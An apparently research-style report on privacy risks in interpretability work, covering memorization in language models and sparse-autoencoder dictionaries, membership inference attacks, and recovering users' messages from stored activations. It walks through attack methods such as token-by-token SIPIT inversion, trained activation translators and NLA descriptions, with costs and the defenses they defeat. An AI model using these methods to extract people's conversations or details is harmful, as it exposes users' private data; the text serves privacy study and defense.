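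Capacity sets an upper limit on how much a model can memorize. A random ten-digit phone number contains about 33 bits, so at 3.6 bits per parameter it would fit in ten parameters. Almost any network therefore has room for a few people's secrets, and the privacy risk depends on whether it memorizes them during training.

### Large training sets and small ones

With ordinary text, Morris and colleagues found that models memorized individual passages until they reached their capacity, then relied increasingly on patterns that many passages share. This makes membership inference harder as the dataset grows. The researchers tested a simple attack on a version of GPT-2 with 1.56 billion parameters, using a score on which 0.5 means guessing and 1 means no errors. The attack scored 0.96 after the model trained on 19 million short passages (less than one token per parameter) and 0.55 after it trained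 on 171 million (about seven tokens per parameter). Current language models train on at least 100 tokens per parameter, and the researchers predict that at that ratio the attack would do no better than chance on an average passage.

*Strong Membership Inference Attacks on Massive Datasets and (Moderately) Large Language Models* (Hayes, Shumailov and colleagues, 2025) reports a test of one of the strongest available attacks for detecting whether a record was in a model's training data. For each attack, the researchers trained 128 reference models, some with a given record and some without it, to learn how its presence changes a model's behaviour. They measured success by AUC, the probability that the attack gives a random training record a higher score than a random outside record, where 0.5 is chance. AUC ranged from 0.55 to 0.70 for models of 10 million to 1 billion parameters trained on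 their data once, at 20 tokens per parameter. The attack was better than guessing but still weak, and few attackers could afford to train so many reference models.

Fine-tuning, in which developers continue training an existing model on a smaller, more specialized dataset, is much riskier. *Powerful Training-Free Membership Inference Against Fine-Tuned Autoregressive Language Models* (Ilić, Stanojević and Cvejoski, 2026) describes an attack that infers whether a passage was in the fine-tuning data. The researchers fine-tuned the 124-million-parameter GPT-2 on 10,000 passages of 128 tokens each, or about one token for every hundred parameters. The attack uses the places in a passage where the model's best guess is wrong. If the passage was in the training data, fine-tuning will usually have made the correct token more probable there.

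On Wikipedia text, the attack identified 66.3% of the training passages while wrongly flagging 1% of passages that weren't in the training data. The previous best attack identified 17.5%. On news articles, the result depended heavily on how many of the model's weights the researchers had trained. LoRA, a popular way to save computing power, leaves the original weights unchanged and trains a small add-on.

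| Model | Training passages identified, all weights trained | With LoRA |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 (124 million parameters) | 82.6% | 1.5% |
| GPT-2 XL (1.5 billion) | 98.6% | 7.7% |
| Llama 2 (7 billion) | 99.0% | 17.6% |

All the figures in the table assume a 1% false alarm rate, which can still produce more false alarms than correct detections. If an attacker tests 100,000 messages and only 100 were in the training data, a detector that catches 83% of those will find 83 and wrongly flag about 1,000 others. The attack is more worrying when someone already has good reason to suspect that a particular record was in the training data. It also helps with extraction, because attacks like the one on GPT-2 generate many passages and then use a membership test to pick out those that came from the training data.

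### What the model has to predict

Developers usually fine-tune a chatbot to reply to a given message, and compute the loss only on the reply. Schwarzschild, Thakkar and colleagues (2026), in *Unmasking the Secret Code*, tested how this affects memorization. At OpenAI, they fine-tuned the company's open model GPT-OSS-20B to sort bank customers' questions by topic. Their 10,003 training examples included canaries for 64 invented customers, each with a four-digit reference that the model had to repeat in its reply. In some runs the customer's message contained the reference. In others the researchers redacted it from the message, so the model could produce the right digits only by remembering which customer they belonged to.

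For the final test, the researchers hid the reference in every case. After training on redacted messages, median exposure reached the maximum of 13.3 once each canary had appeared 16 times. Median exposure was still below 1.2 at 64 appearances for models trained on messages that showed the reference. These models had learned to copy the reference from the message, and when the researchers put a different number there, the models copied that number instead. Models that read codes from screenshots gave a similar result. When the researchers disguised the codes, for instance by writing them in binary, exposure usually fell in between.

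By this evidence, a model trained only to write Ines's letter would memorize little about her, because it could copy her name and school from her message and the letter wouldn't mention dialysis. But if the developers also trained it to predict her own words, it would have to produce "Varga" after "I'm Ines" with no earlier text to copy from, much as in the redacted runs. This inference extends results on four-digit codes to a person's name, and Schwarzschild and colleagues warn that their canaries do not show how much risk natural records face.

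In *Unintended Memorization of Sensitive Information in Fine-Tuned Language Models*, Szep, Marin Ruiz and colleagues (2026) tested more realistic conditions by training models to write follow-up plans from 26,306 discharge summaries from a Munich hospital. Patients' and doctors' names could appear in the summaries but not in the plans. To attack a model, the researchers gave it the 50 tokens before a name. In a stronger version of the attack, they also gave it the name's first letter.

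With the stronger attack, a Llama model with a billion parameters completed 25 names correctly before fine-tuning and 91 afterwards, but both totals came from only 15 distinct names. With an 8-billion-parameter model, correct completions fell from 83 to 48. With the basic attack, the smaller model produced 1,334 distinct names from the hospital's records, whether or not they were the correct ones, up from 719 before fine-tuning. However, results varied widely between runs, and a common surname could match by chance. The study is decent evidence that fine-tuning makes models more confident about names in their training data, but much weaker evidence that an outsider could learn who was a patient. The researchers also fine-tuned the models using small LoRA add-ons, which probably reduced memorization.

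Repetition did not reliably predict memorization. The number of times a name appeared in the hospital's training data explained less than 24% of the variation in how often the attack produced it. Names in page headers were among the most frequent, yet the model memorized them only when the researchers raised the learning rate, the size of each training step, about tenfold. In the canary experiments, by contrast, more copies of the same kind of secret reliably raised exposure until it reached the maximum. This is probably because repetition matters among details that are equally useful for the model to learn, but predicts little across a mixed collection of documents.

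### Why the average can look healthy

Developers guard against overfitting by testing a model on text they have held back and stopping training when the loss on that text, called the validation loss, stops improving. Carlini and colleagues found that this did not prevent memorization of a canary, a random sequence they had inserted into the training data. The canary's exposure, a measure of how strongly the model had memorized it, rose fastest while the model was still improving. By the time validation loss reached its minimum, the model already ranked the canary as more likely than any alternative sequence. Dropout and weight decay, two standard remedies for overfitting, made no difference to its exposure.

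Ustaomeroglu and colleagues explain how this can happen. They split a dataset in half, train one model on each half, and compare the probabilities that the two models give to a token from the first half:

$$A = \ln p_{\text{seen}} - \ln p_{\text{unseen}}$$

General knowledge raises both probabilities and cancels out, so $A$ measures the effect of training the first model on that particular record. Averaged over all the training tokens, $A$ is expected to equal the gap between validation loss and training loss, the usual measure of overfitting. But this average can hide strong memorization of a short string. Suppose a file of 10,000 tokens contains a ten-digit phone number, one token per digit, and the first model gives each digit a probability of 0.8 where the second gives it 0.1. $A$ is then about 2 for each digit, but the phone number adds only 0.002 to the average for the file.

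In one experiment, researchers trained models on 2,000 invented job applications. Twenty of them asked for the applicant's favourite number, which was random and appeared nowhere in the application. When a model was trained on only those twenty, its validation loss was best after one pass, so early stopping limited memorization. When a model was trained on all 2,000, the ordinary applications kept the validation loss improving for several more passes. Each pass repeated the twenty numbers, and the model memorized them far more strongly than the one trained on the twenty alone.

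Real names and phone numbers are likewise a few unpredictable details in otherwise predictable text. In student essays that contained them, memorization rose throughout training. Across the team's datasets, memorization also increased with smaller training sets and higher learning rates, and it usually kept rising well after validation loss reached its lowest point.

Model size had no consistent effect when training stopped at that point. Hayes and colleagues also found no steady trend with size. Their attack worked best against a model with 85 million parameters and worst against one with 489 million. Larger models memorize more in some studies, including the LoRA results above, but size alone is not enough to predict how much a model will leak.

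### Does memorization get too much attention?

*Position: Privacy Is Not Just Memorization!* (Mireshghallah and Li, 2025) argues that privacy research focuses too much on memorization. Mireshghallah and Li classified 1,322 papers on AI and privacy from leading conferences between 2016 and 2025, and found that 48.4% dealt with leaks of training data. Less than 8% covered chatbots that infer private facts, software agents that pass on users' data, or tools that assemble scattered public details about someone. They argue that these threats, and breaches at the companies that store chats, are more pressing than memorization. In January 2025, for example, security researchers found an open database at the AI company DeepSeek containing more than a million lines of logs, some with chat histories that an intruder could read without extracting anything from a model.

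Some researchers call verbatim recitation of pretraining data "overrated", partly because extraction usually requires text that appeared several times. Results from very large datasets support this view, at least for the average record. But these researchers explicitly exempt fine-tuning, where datasets are smaller, models train on the same examples more times, and the text may come from users. Much of the evidence that large-scale pretraining is relatively safe also comes from the memorization research they consider excessive, so the number of papers on the topic is a poor measure of wasted effort.

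A low average attack success rate can also hide the people at greatest risk. Ustaomeroglu and colleagues cite a 2026 audit of medical-imaging models in which a membership attack barely beat chance overall but was almost perfect for some patients, disproportionately those from under-represented groups. Those models analysed images, not text, but the result is a good reason to doubt that a low average means everyone is safe. Once strangers have downloaded a model's weights, memorized details are also harder to remove than a stored log.

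### Predicting leakage from a training setup

Estimating the risk from a new system first requires knowing how much data it had per trainable parameter and how many times it trained on that data. Hayes and colleagues trained one small model once on a full dataset and another twice on half of it, so that both processed the same number of tokens. AUC was 0.62 for the first model and 0.74 for the second. The comparison can't separate the effect of the second pass from that of the smaller dataset, but many fine-tuning projects use small datasets and make multiple passes over them.

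Memorization also depends on when a record appears in training, and the learning rate changes this effect. Schwarzschild and colleagues placed eight copies of each canary in the first, middle or last fifth of training. With a constant learning rate, median exposure was 3.7, 8.7 and 13.3, so the model memorized the latest canaries most. When the rate fell towards zero, as it does in many training runs, the pattern reversed, and median exposure for the last group was only 1.3. A developer who adds sensitive chats in a final stage of training therefore needs to know the learning rate at that stage.

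The surrounding data can also change the result. In the same study, canaries that appeared four times had a median exposure of 3.4 when every canary appeared four times, but reached the maximum exposure when other canaries appeared more often. A test with a few isolated canaries could therefore underestimate the risk in a log full of similar records, such as support tickets that all end with an account number.

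Which attacks are possible depends on the attacker's access to the model. The attack by Ilić and colleagues needs the probability of each token and a copy of the model from before fine-tuning, or a similar public model. An ordinary chat window provides neither, but anyone who downloads the weights of a fine-tuned open model can usually obtain both.

The training task may matter most, since the OpenAI canaries with visible codes left almost no trace after 64 repetitions. Language models learn to predict tokens, whereas a dictionary learns to rebuild an activation it receives in full. It is not obvious that memorization follows the same rules in both.

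## Can stored activations be turned back into the conversation?

Even a dictionary that memorizes nothing has to train on activations, which a research team may keep on disk or share with colleagues. Someone with the complete set of activations for a message and a copy of the model can recover the message, often word for word. This applies to Ines's message even though its activations are stored as a few dozen lists of numbers, with no name, no school and no mention of dialysis, so removing the text doesn't anonymize activations in any technical sense. Researchers know much less about whether a message can be recovered from only some of its activations.

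The 500 million activations that Liu and colleagues used would fill about four terabytes at two bytes per number, so a project also has a practical reason to delete them. Neuronpedia offers more than five terabytes of activations, explanations and metadata. Much of this can be read without an attack, because a dashboard shows how strongly a feature activated beside the passage that activated it.

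### Testing one token at a time

Nikolaou, Mencattini and colleagues (2025) proved in *Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible* that two different prompts almost never give a model the same activation at the last token. Exceptions exist, for instance when two vocabulary entries have identical vectors, but ordinary training from random starting weights has zero probability of producing one. The researchers also compared activations from 100,000 prompts, about five billion pairs, and found no two alike.

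Activations that are unique to a text are useful to an attacker only if the text can be recovered from them. *Language Model Memory and Memory Models for Language* (2026) makes this distinction, calling a model invertible only if someone can find the inverse in practice. Nikolaou and colleagues found such an inverse, an algorithm called SIPIT, which needs the model's weights and the activation of every token at one layer.

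SIPIT works because a chatbot processes text from left to right, so the activation at position $t$ depends only on the tokens up to $t$. Suppose, for simplicity, that each word is one token and that an attacker has already recovered "I'm Ines".

1. The attacker adds a candidate, such as "Smith", and runs the model on "I'm Ines Smith".
2. They compare the new activation at that position with the stored one.
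3. If the two differ, they try another candidate. "Varga" gives a match, so they keep it.
4. They move to the next position and repeat the process with "I'm Ines Varga" as the known text.

For a message of 20 tokens and a vocabulary of 128,000, the worst case is

$$20 \times 128{,}000 = 2{,}560{,}000 \text{ tests}$$

An attacker who had to guess the whole message at once would face $128{,}000^{20}$ possibilities, a number with 103 digits. SIPIT also avoids most of the 2.56 million tests by calculating how the input would have to change to reduce the mismatch, then trying the tokens nearest to that changed input first. On Llama-3.1-8B, it tested about 0.2% of the vocabulary per token on average, or roughly 270 candidates.

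### How well the attacks work

In *Recovering Input Text from Hidden States*, Słowikowski and Majewski (2026) ran the released SIPIT code on 100 short prompts from web pages and recovered all of them. They also tested their own slower search, which finishes adjusting a continuous guess before choosing a token. In *Depth Gives a False Sense of Privacy*, Dong, Meng and colleagues (2025) attacked much longer texts, including descriptions of medical symptoms. They also considered an attacker without the model's weights, such as an outside safety auditor, who can collect activations for their own texts and train a second model to translate activations into words.

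| Attack | Weights needed? | Model | Text length | Recovery |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SIPIT, Nikolaou and colleagues | Yes | GPT-2 Small | 20 tokens | 100% of prompts exact |
| SIPIT, Nikolaou and colleagues | Yes | Mistral-7B and Llama-3.1-8B, weights compressed to 4 bits | 10 tokens | 100% exact |
| Continuous search, Słowikowski and Majewski | Yes | GPT-2 Small | 10 tokens | 67% exact, or 98% with a longer and wider search |
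| Optimization, Dong and colleagues | Yes | Llama-3-8B-Instruct, middle layer | One prompt of 4,112 tokens | Token overlap of 87 out of 100 |
| Trained translator, Dong and colleagues | No | Llama-3.1-8B, middle layer | 26 tokens on average | 61% exact |
| Trained translator, Dong and colleagues | No | Llama-3.1-8B, middle layer | 89 tokens on average | 13% exact |

Exact recovery is a strict standard for long texts. Dong and colleagues recovered none of their longest medical prompts perfectly, but with the best settings, token overlap averaged about 97. In one 384-token message about a family dispute, the attack produced "boyfriend" where the user had written "friend" and added some stray characters, but a reader could still follow the whole story.

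The errors also tend not to involve the words that matter most for privacy. When Słowikowski and Majewski's search failed, it usually confused very common tokens, such as "the", "and" and the comma, whose vectors lie close together. It recovered names, technical terms and digits much more reliably. By that pattern, an attacker would be more likely to recover "Varga" and "dialysis" correctly than "to my". The attacker can also check the result without seeing the original, by running the recovered text through the model and comparing its activations with the stored ones.

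Activations from deep layers seem to contain more than abstract meaning. In tests on Llama 2 with short prompts, Dong and colleagues' exact recovery rate fell from 53% at layer 2 to 32% at layer 16 and 4% at the last layer. But this decline probably reflects the difficulty of their search more than any loss of information. Słowikowski and Majewski worked entirely on the last layer of GPT-2, and Nikolaou and colleagues found that SIPIT took only slightly longer at deep layers than at shallow ones.

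The computing time needed gives more protection, at least to people no attacker is targeting. SIPIT took about nine minutes to recover ten tokens from the compressed Llama-3.1-8B on one graphics processor. At that speed, a 200-token message would take three hours, and the 400 million chat tokens that Kissane and colleagues used for one dictionary would take about 700 years. Other methods need less computing time. The activation-only attack in *LLM-Attack Suite* (2026) runs 32 public documents through the model and fits a linear map from activations to the vectors that represent tokens. The map gives a shortlist of candidate tokens for each position, and the attacker keeps the combinations whose recomputed activations match the stored ones.

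Keeping the model's weights private also helps, but not reliably. Many private models are modified versions of public ones, so Dong and colleagues attacked a medical version of Llama 3 using an imitation built from the public model. Token overlap on mental-health prompts reached only 43. Their trained translators were much less affected by such differences between models. One trained on activations from Llama 3.1 scored 79 on activations from Llama 3. It did worse on unfamiliar text, scoring only 41 on requests for computer code.

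### What survives partial release

Interpretability projects often keep less than the full, ordered set of activations that these attacks assume. Goodfire, for example, shuffled its activations before saving them. An attacker could still start from the fixed markers that open every chat, test each possible next token, and look for a match anywhere in the file. If the project had kept activations for only a random sample of tokens from each conversation, the attacker would soon reach a token with no saved activation. Getting past one missing token would mean testing pairs of tokens, of which there are 16 billion. Both conclusions follow from how SIPIT works, but there seems to be no published test of either.

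In theory, the last token's activation identifies everything before it. Nikolaou and colleagues say recovering the text from that activation alone is "possible in principle", but they leave an efficient method to future work. *Physical Side-Channel Attacks on Edge LLMs* (2026) describes an approximate method. The researchers ran public prompts through Llama 3.2 1B to make 2.68 million pairs of prompts and activations, then trained a decoder to write the prompt from a single vector. The aim is to recover the prompt's meaning, so output with wrong words can still count as a success.

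Recovering text is much easier for someone who already knows most of it. Suppose a colleague has Ines's message with only the word "dialysis" blacked out, plus one activation from later in the same message. They could insert each of 1,000 medical terms, run the model on each version and see which one produces a matching activation. This is an inference from the uniqueness result, and it requires the rest of the message to be exact.

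For activations averaged over tokens, the closest precedent is the older research on text embeddings. An embedding is a single vector that represents a whole passage, often made by averaging over its tokens, and search engines use embeddings to find similar documents. *Text Embeddings Reveal (Almost) As Much As Text* (2023) introduced a program that guesses the passage, then repeatedly corrects the guess to bring its embedding closer to the original embedding. *How Much Do Modern Embeddings Reveal?* (2026) builds on that code to attack commercial embedding models. Unlike an average of a chatbot's activations, however, embeddings are trained to summarize meaning.

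In *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*, Bazzani and Mossing (2026) averaged a chatbot's activations over as many as 256 tokens and used a tool to describe the averages in English. A secret word that the model represented mainly at one token became harder to recover as the average covered more tokens. Signs that the model had invented a record were present throughout a passage, and they became easier to detect until the average extended beyond that passage. A single mention of dialysis would probably fade like the secret word, while a long conversation about living with it would not. Instead of averaging, some probe builders, including Tillman and Mossing, keep the largest value in each dimension of the vector, and none of these studies tests what can be recovered from the result.

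**Rounded or noisy values.** Nikolaou and colleagues proved that SIPIT still succeeds if the error in each stored activation is small enough:

$$\|\mathbf{e}_t\| < \tfrac{1}{2}\Delta_t$$

Here $\mathbf{e}_t$ is the error at position $t$, and $\Delta_t$ is the smallest distance between the activations that any two candidate tokens would produce there. Within that limit, the stored vector is still closest to the correct token's activation. With larger errors, the nearest candidate may still be correct, but this is no longer guaranteed.

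Rounding stored activations protects them less than adding random noise of the same size, because an attacker who knows the rounding rule can round each candidate's activation the same way before comparing. The published tests, by Nikolaou and colleagues and by Dong and colleagues, compressed the model's weights instead of rounding the stored activations. Compressing the weights changes the activations slightly, and it barely reduced recovery.

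Dong and colleagues added random noise to activations, but the noise did not stop their trained translator before making the activations useless for answering exam questions. When they instead set at least 70% of the entries to zero at random, the model's answers were close to guesswork, but the recovered texts still scored above 70 out of 100 for similarity in meaning. In their other experiments, though, a similarity of about 70 went with fewer than half the tokens being right. The optimization attack failed even at the lowest noise level. A team training a dictionary might be able to tolerate more noise than a team that needs the model to keep answering questions, but these experiments didn't measure that.

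An attacker who wants only one fact may need much less data. *Privacy Leakage from Recurrent State in LLM Inference* (2026) examines a Granite model that keeps a running memory of the conversation. Using a random 0.149% of that memory, an attacker identified a person's private condition in 69% of cases in one run and 83% in another, compared with 25% for guessing. Moderate noise reduced this to about half of cases, and twice as much noise reduced it to about 40%. The memory is so large that 0.149% of it is still 8,192 numbers, twice as many as in one Llama-3.1-8B activation.

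**Only the active features.** A project might save each token's feature strengths and delete the activation, or keep only a list of which features were active. This sounds like a drastic reduction, but such a list can still distinguish a huge number of cases. With 50 features active out of 131,072, the number of possible lists is

$$\binom{131{,}072}{50} \approx 2^{636}$$

whereas specifying one token from a vocabulary of 128,000 takes only 17 bits. Real features don't combine freely, so 636 bits is an upper limit. An attacker with the dictionary could adapt SIPIT by running each candidate through the model and the dictionary and comparing the resulting features with the saved ones. The right token would always match, apart from tiny differences in arithmetic. What nobody knows is how many wrong tokens would match too.

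*A Privacy Study of Sparse Collaborative Inference* (2026) reports the nearest experiment, which used images. It separates the positions of the active entries in a sparse activation from their values. Most of the leakage, including of people's identities, came from the positions. The values added little when the attacker had the right positions, and nothing without them. Making the activations sparser reduced the amount of data much faster than it reduced the leakage. If dictionary features behave similarly, deleting their strengths but keeping the list of active features would do very little to protect privacy, though this appears not to have been tested on a language model's dictionary.

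### Tools that put activations into words

Some interpretability tools are built to translate activations into text. The best known are natural language autoencoders, or NLAs, which Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, developed at Anthropic. An NLA consists of two adapted copies of the model under study. The verbalizer, $V$, receives one activation and writes a few short paragraphs about it. The reconstructor, $R$, sees only those paragraphs and tries to rebuild the activation. Training reduces the error of the round trip:

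$$\text{loss} = \|\mathbf{h} - R(V(\mathbf{h}))\|^2$$

where $\mathbf{h}$ is the original activation. The team's NLAs recovered 60% to 80% of the variation in activations this way.

A description could score well by repeating the user's words, and the descriptions do sometimes quote whole sentences from the conversation. They can't reproduce a long conversation in full, because each description has fewer than 500 tokens. For comparison, the researchers also trained models called PastLens to write out the 1 to 50 tokens before a given activation. They wanted a good starting point for models that answer questions about activations, but this task is activation inversion. They don't report how often PastLens got the words right.

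*Selecting The Most Informative Tokens in Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) discusses the objection that such tools only rephrase nearby text. The researchers gave identical text to versions of a model that other researchers had trained to conceal the word "moon", "ship" or "snow". The descriptions named the right word at 14% to 27% of positions, so they must have drawn on something besides the text. The tools had been trained on the original models but worked on the modified versions without retraining. Ines's privacy would be at risk under either explanation, since a description could expose what she wrote or what the model had inferred about her.

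Bazzani and Mossing measured such inferences by asking Qwen3-8B to identify the native language of essay writers, out of nine languages, and the age group of bloggers, out of three. The model was usually more accurate when it read descriptions of four to eight activations than when it read the text itself. Claude Opus 4.8, reading only the text, was much more accurate than Qwen3-8B was with either. The descriptions therefore add little for someone who has the conversation and a strong model, but they matter more for someone who has only the activations.

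A description can also be wrong. In one example from Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), the tool invented the phrase "Wearing my white jacket", and the company advises reading descriptions for their themes. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that broad claims were true more often than specific ones, as were claims that recurred across several tokens. "A school employee asking about medical leave" would therefore be more trustworthy than a particular surname. A description may also be accurate about the model but false about the user. An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 misidentified an English-speaking user as a native Russian speaker, and the descriptions reflected that error.

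Anthropic has already run these tools on conversations from Claude.ai users who had agreed to let the company train on their data. Outsiders can also use them: *Natural Language Autoencoders* (Lin and Chanin, 2026) describes a public service on Neuronpedia for Gemma 3 27B and Llama 3.3 70B. By default it allows 120 requests an hour, each covering up to 16 tokens, so three requests would cover every token of a message as short as Ines's. Visitors normally supply the text themselves, so they learn little they didn't already know. The greater risk is that anyone can download the tools and apply them to a file of stored activations from a matching model and layer. These studies don't measure how often that would reveal a real user's name or diagnosis.

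Deleting the activations and keeping the descriptions would not be safe either. Šekrst and Geld (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining*, point out that the training rewards a description for identifying an activation, whether or not the description is true. They mean this as a criticism of NLAs as explanations, but it matters for privacy too. A description that never mentions Ines, or gets her story wrong, may still let the reconstructor approximate the activation behind her message. These studies also don't test whether that approximation is good enough to recover her words.

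## Can a dictionary memorize the people in its training data?

Even a project that deletes its stored activations and publishes no example passages still has the dictionary's weights, which might retain details of Ines's message.

Nobody appears to have published an attempt to extract a training record from a dictionary's weights, or to test whether a record was in a dictionary's training data. The evidence comes from theory, related networks, and studies that used dictionaries or activations to examine what a language model had memorized. It suggests that a large dictionary is unlikely to retain a message that appeared once in its training data, but it is much less reassuring about text that appeared hundreds of times.

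### Storing examples instead of patterns

The theoretical case for memorization starts with a toy model. Henighan, Carter and colleagues (2023), in *Superposition, Memorization, and Double Descent*, trained tiny networks to compress a list of 10,000 numbers into two and then rebuild the list:

$$\mathbf{h} = W\mathbf{x}, \qquad \hat{\mathbf{x}} = \mathrm{ReLU}(W^{\top}\mathbf{h} + \mathbf{b})$$

Here $\mathbf{x}$ is the original list, $\mathbf{h}$ is the compressed pair, $W$ is a learned table with two rows and 10,000 columns, and $\mathbf{b}$ is a list of learned offsets. Each of the 10,000 numbers in $\mathbf{x}$ stands for one feature of an imaginary world. A feature is zero 99.9% of the time, so a typical example has about ten active features. The researchers scaled every example to length 1.

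The network couldn't represent 10,000 features with two numbers, so it had to ignore most of them. With a large training set, it learned five features and pointed them in evenly spaced directions, like the corners of a pentagon. With a small training set, it gave evenly spaced directions to the training examples instead. It could rebuild those examples, but it had learned nothing useful about new ones.

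In experiments published with Henighan and colleagues' paper, Adam Jermyn, an independent researcher who replicated the work, found that the networks switched to general features once the training set contained each feature roughly ten times. Jermyn also tried repeating a single example in a training set of 30,000. Two or three copies made no visible difference, but with five copies, the network used one of its five directions for that example, leaving four for general features.

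A rough calculation suggests why as few as five copies were enough. Each of the 30,000 training examples has a squared length of 1, so the total is 30,000, or an average of 3 for each of the 10,000 features. Five copies of one example add up to 5, so rebuilding that example removed more error than learning an average feature would have.

Anthropic's *Circuits Updates — July 2023* (2023) later reported a different boundary. With better-tuned training, memorizing gave a lower training loss than general features up to about 500,000 examples. Above about 1,000 examples, however, the networks stored clusters of examples with shared features instead of single examples. If dictionaries behave similarly, a feature is more likely to form around many similar messages from one heavy user than around a single message from Ines.

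The toy networks also had far more opportunity to memorize than most dictionaries do. Each of their 50,000 training steps used the whole training set, so they processed every example 50,000 times. Large dictionaries are often trained on a single pass through their data, and Tillman and Mossing's was trained on only eight. A dictionary also has many more features than its input has numbers, whereas the toy network had to represent everything with two numbers. This gives a dictionary more room for both general and rare patterns.

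### How a repeated line could earn its own feature

Training tends to use each of a dictionary's limited features where it lowers the loss most. The total saving from a feature is roughly

$$\text{saving} = N \times \Delta$$

where $N$ is the number of training tokens on which the feature fires and $\Delta$ is the average reduction in loss on each of them.

Suppose a user's signature contains the word "Holmby". In this example, with invented numbers, shared features reconstruct that word's activation with a loss of 20, and a feature devoted to the word would cut the loss to 2. If the signature appears once, the devoted feature reduces the total loss by 18. If the user pasted it into 300 conversations, the reduction is 5,400, slightly more than the 5,000 from a general feature that reduces the loss by 0.1 on each of 50,000 tokens. Repetition can therefore make a personal detail worth storing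 in the dictionary.

Whether a dictionary memorizes a piece of text also depends on where the text appears in the conversation. A chatbot's activation for a word depends on everything before it, so a signature at the end of 300 different letters produces 300 different activations, and a single feature might not fit any of them very well. Repeated text at the very start of a chat produces nearly the same activations every time, because nothing before it varies.

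Some chatbots let users save a few lines about themselves, which the system inserts at the start of every conversation. If Ines had saved "I teach at Holmby Primary and have dialysis on Tuesdays", each of her chats could add an identical set of vectors to the training data. By this reasoning, a dictionary is most likely to memorize someone from a saved profile, though nobody seems to have tested this. Public datasets contain few saved profiles, but a company's own logs could contain millions.

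*Mapping the Latent Space of Llama 3.3 70B* (McGrath, Balsam and colleagues, 2024) plots the features of Goodfire's dictionary on a map, with similar features close together. Features for special tokens and for repetitive parts of chats, such as the line giving the model's knowledge cutoff date, were often far from the rest. The researchers suggest that the dictionary and the language model may have memorized these parts because they recur so often, which would fit the argument above. But special tokens also tend to have very large activations, which could isolate their features on the map without any memorization. Goodfire didn't test which explanation was right, and a line that appears in every chat reveals nothing about any one user.

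The same dictionary did reflect the general content of its training data. Goodfire removed about 3.5% of its features before release, and about 30% from the dictionary for the smaller Llama 3.1 8B. Some of the removed features never fired, but many of the others concerned graphic descriptions of crimes, which McGrath and colleagues trace to parts of LMSYS-Chat-1M. The map also had a cluster of features for names, citations and placeholders. A list of features can therefore show what kinds of conversation a dataset contains without identifying anyone who took part.

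### How much room does a dictionary have?

Consider a dictionary with 65,536 features for a model whose activations have 8,192 numbers, as Llama 3.3 70B's do. Every feature needs an encoder vector, a decoder vector and an offset, and the whole dictionary shares one starting point. The number of parameters is

$$2 \times 65{,}536 \times 8{,}192 + 65{,}536 + 8{,}192 = 1{,}073{,}815{,}552$$

or about 1.07 billion. For the size of LMSYS-Chat-1M, a usable estimate is the 400 million tokens that Kissane and colleagues took from it.

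| How to count the training data | Amount | Per dictionary parameter |
|---|---|---|
| As text | 400 million tokens | 0.37 tokens |
| As activations | 3.3 trillion numbers | About 3,050 numbers |

The dataset looks small enough for the dictionary to memorize if we count it as text. Morris and colleagues measured a capacity of 3.6 bits per parameter in language models, and at that rate the dictionary could hold about 3.9 billion bits. The 400 million tokens take 6.8 billion bits at 17 bits each, but ordinary text compresses well, so most or all of the conversations might fit. The dataset also has only 0.37 tokens per dictionary parameter, which is in the range where a simple membership attack on a language model was almost perfect.

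The same dataset looks impossible to memorize when it is measured as activations. At 16 bits per number, the activations take up 52 trillion bits, more than 13,000 times the estimated capacity. If each feature were devoted to a different training token, the dictionary would cover only about one token in 6,100.

Neither count is a good guide to how much the dictionary can memorize. Anyone who has the language model can regenerate all 3.3 trillion numbers in the activations from the text, so they contain no more information than the conversations do. But the dictionary doesn't contain a copy of the model, so it can't store the text and compute the activations from it. Its real capacity for people's details lies somewhere between the amounts implied by the two counts, and nobody has measured it. As with language models, a dictionary with room for a few hundred people's details won't necessarily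 store them during training.

*Modelling and Quantifying Membership Information Leakage in Machine Learning* (2020) shows that membership attacks on linear regression, a much simpler system than a dictionary, became less successful as the training set grew and more successful as the number of input variables grew. A dictionary trained on a small clinic's chats should therefore worry its makers more than one of the same size trained on a million public conversations.

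### Why a single message should leave little trace

Most features have to serve a great many people. Goodfire reports that its Llama 3.3 70B dictionary has about 121 active features per token. With 65,536 features and 400 million training tokens, the average feature would fire on

$$\frac{400{,}000{,}000 \times 121}{65{,}536} \approx 740{,}000 \text{ tokens}$$

Ines's message has about 40 tokens. When a dictionary is trained on more text, each feature is shared among even more tokens. The OpenAI dictionary used by Wang and colleagues has 2.1 million features, with 64 active on each token. It was trained on 136 billion tokens in a single pass, so its average feature would have fired on about 4 million of them.

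Averages are a poor guide to the rarest features, though, which are where one person's details would most likely be. *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features* (2025) trained nine dictionaries on the same text, changing only the random starting weights. About 35% of the features in one dictionary had no match in any of the others. The most frequently active features appeared in every dictionary, while the least active ones tended to appear in only one.

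A search of one dictionary could therefore miss a feature that another training run on the same chats would produce. The rare features don't necessarily hold personal details, and may just be arbitrary ways of dividing up general concepts.

We can't tell from a dictionary's performance whether it has memorized people in its training data. *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) reports tests in which researchers replaced a small language model's activations with a dictionary's reconstructions and measured how much of the model's predictive ability remained. A dictionary trained on 5 million tokens preserved 94.5%, and one trained on 25 million preserved 96.1%. Five times as much data added only 1.6 percentage points, so most of the performance must come from patterns common enough to learn from a small sample. But dictionaries with similar scores can have different features,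 and a few features devoted to individuals would barely change the score.

### From a stored vector to words

Even a memorized message would be hard to read. The loss rewards a dictionary for rebuilding vectors, and its weights contain no words at all. Suppose feature 40,112 fires only on "dialysis" in Ines's saved profile. An attacker can reconstruct that token's activation approximately as

$$\mathbf{x} \approx s\,\mathbf{d}_{40112} + \mathbf{c}$$

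The direction $\mathbf{d}_{40112}$ and the starting point $\mathbf{c}$ are both in the downloaded file. Only the strength $s$ is missing, and the attacker can try a range of values. To turn the result into words, they also need the language model, or a tool such as a natural language autoencoder built for it. This requirement gives some protection to dictionaries for private models, but none to a dictionary built on Llama, since anyone can download the model too.

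The attacker would still have only one approximate activation, which isn't enough for SIPIT. A memorized feature might therefore reveal that someone at a primary school is on dialysis without revealing their name. An attacker who already suspected Ines could learn more by running guesses about her through the model and checking which ones activated the feature.

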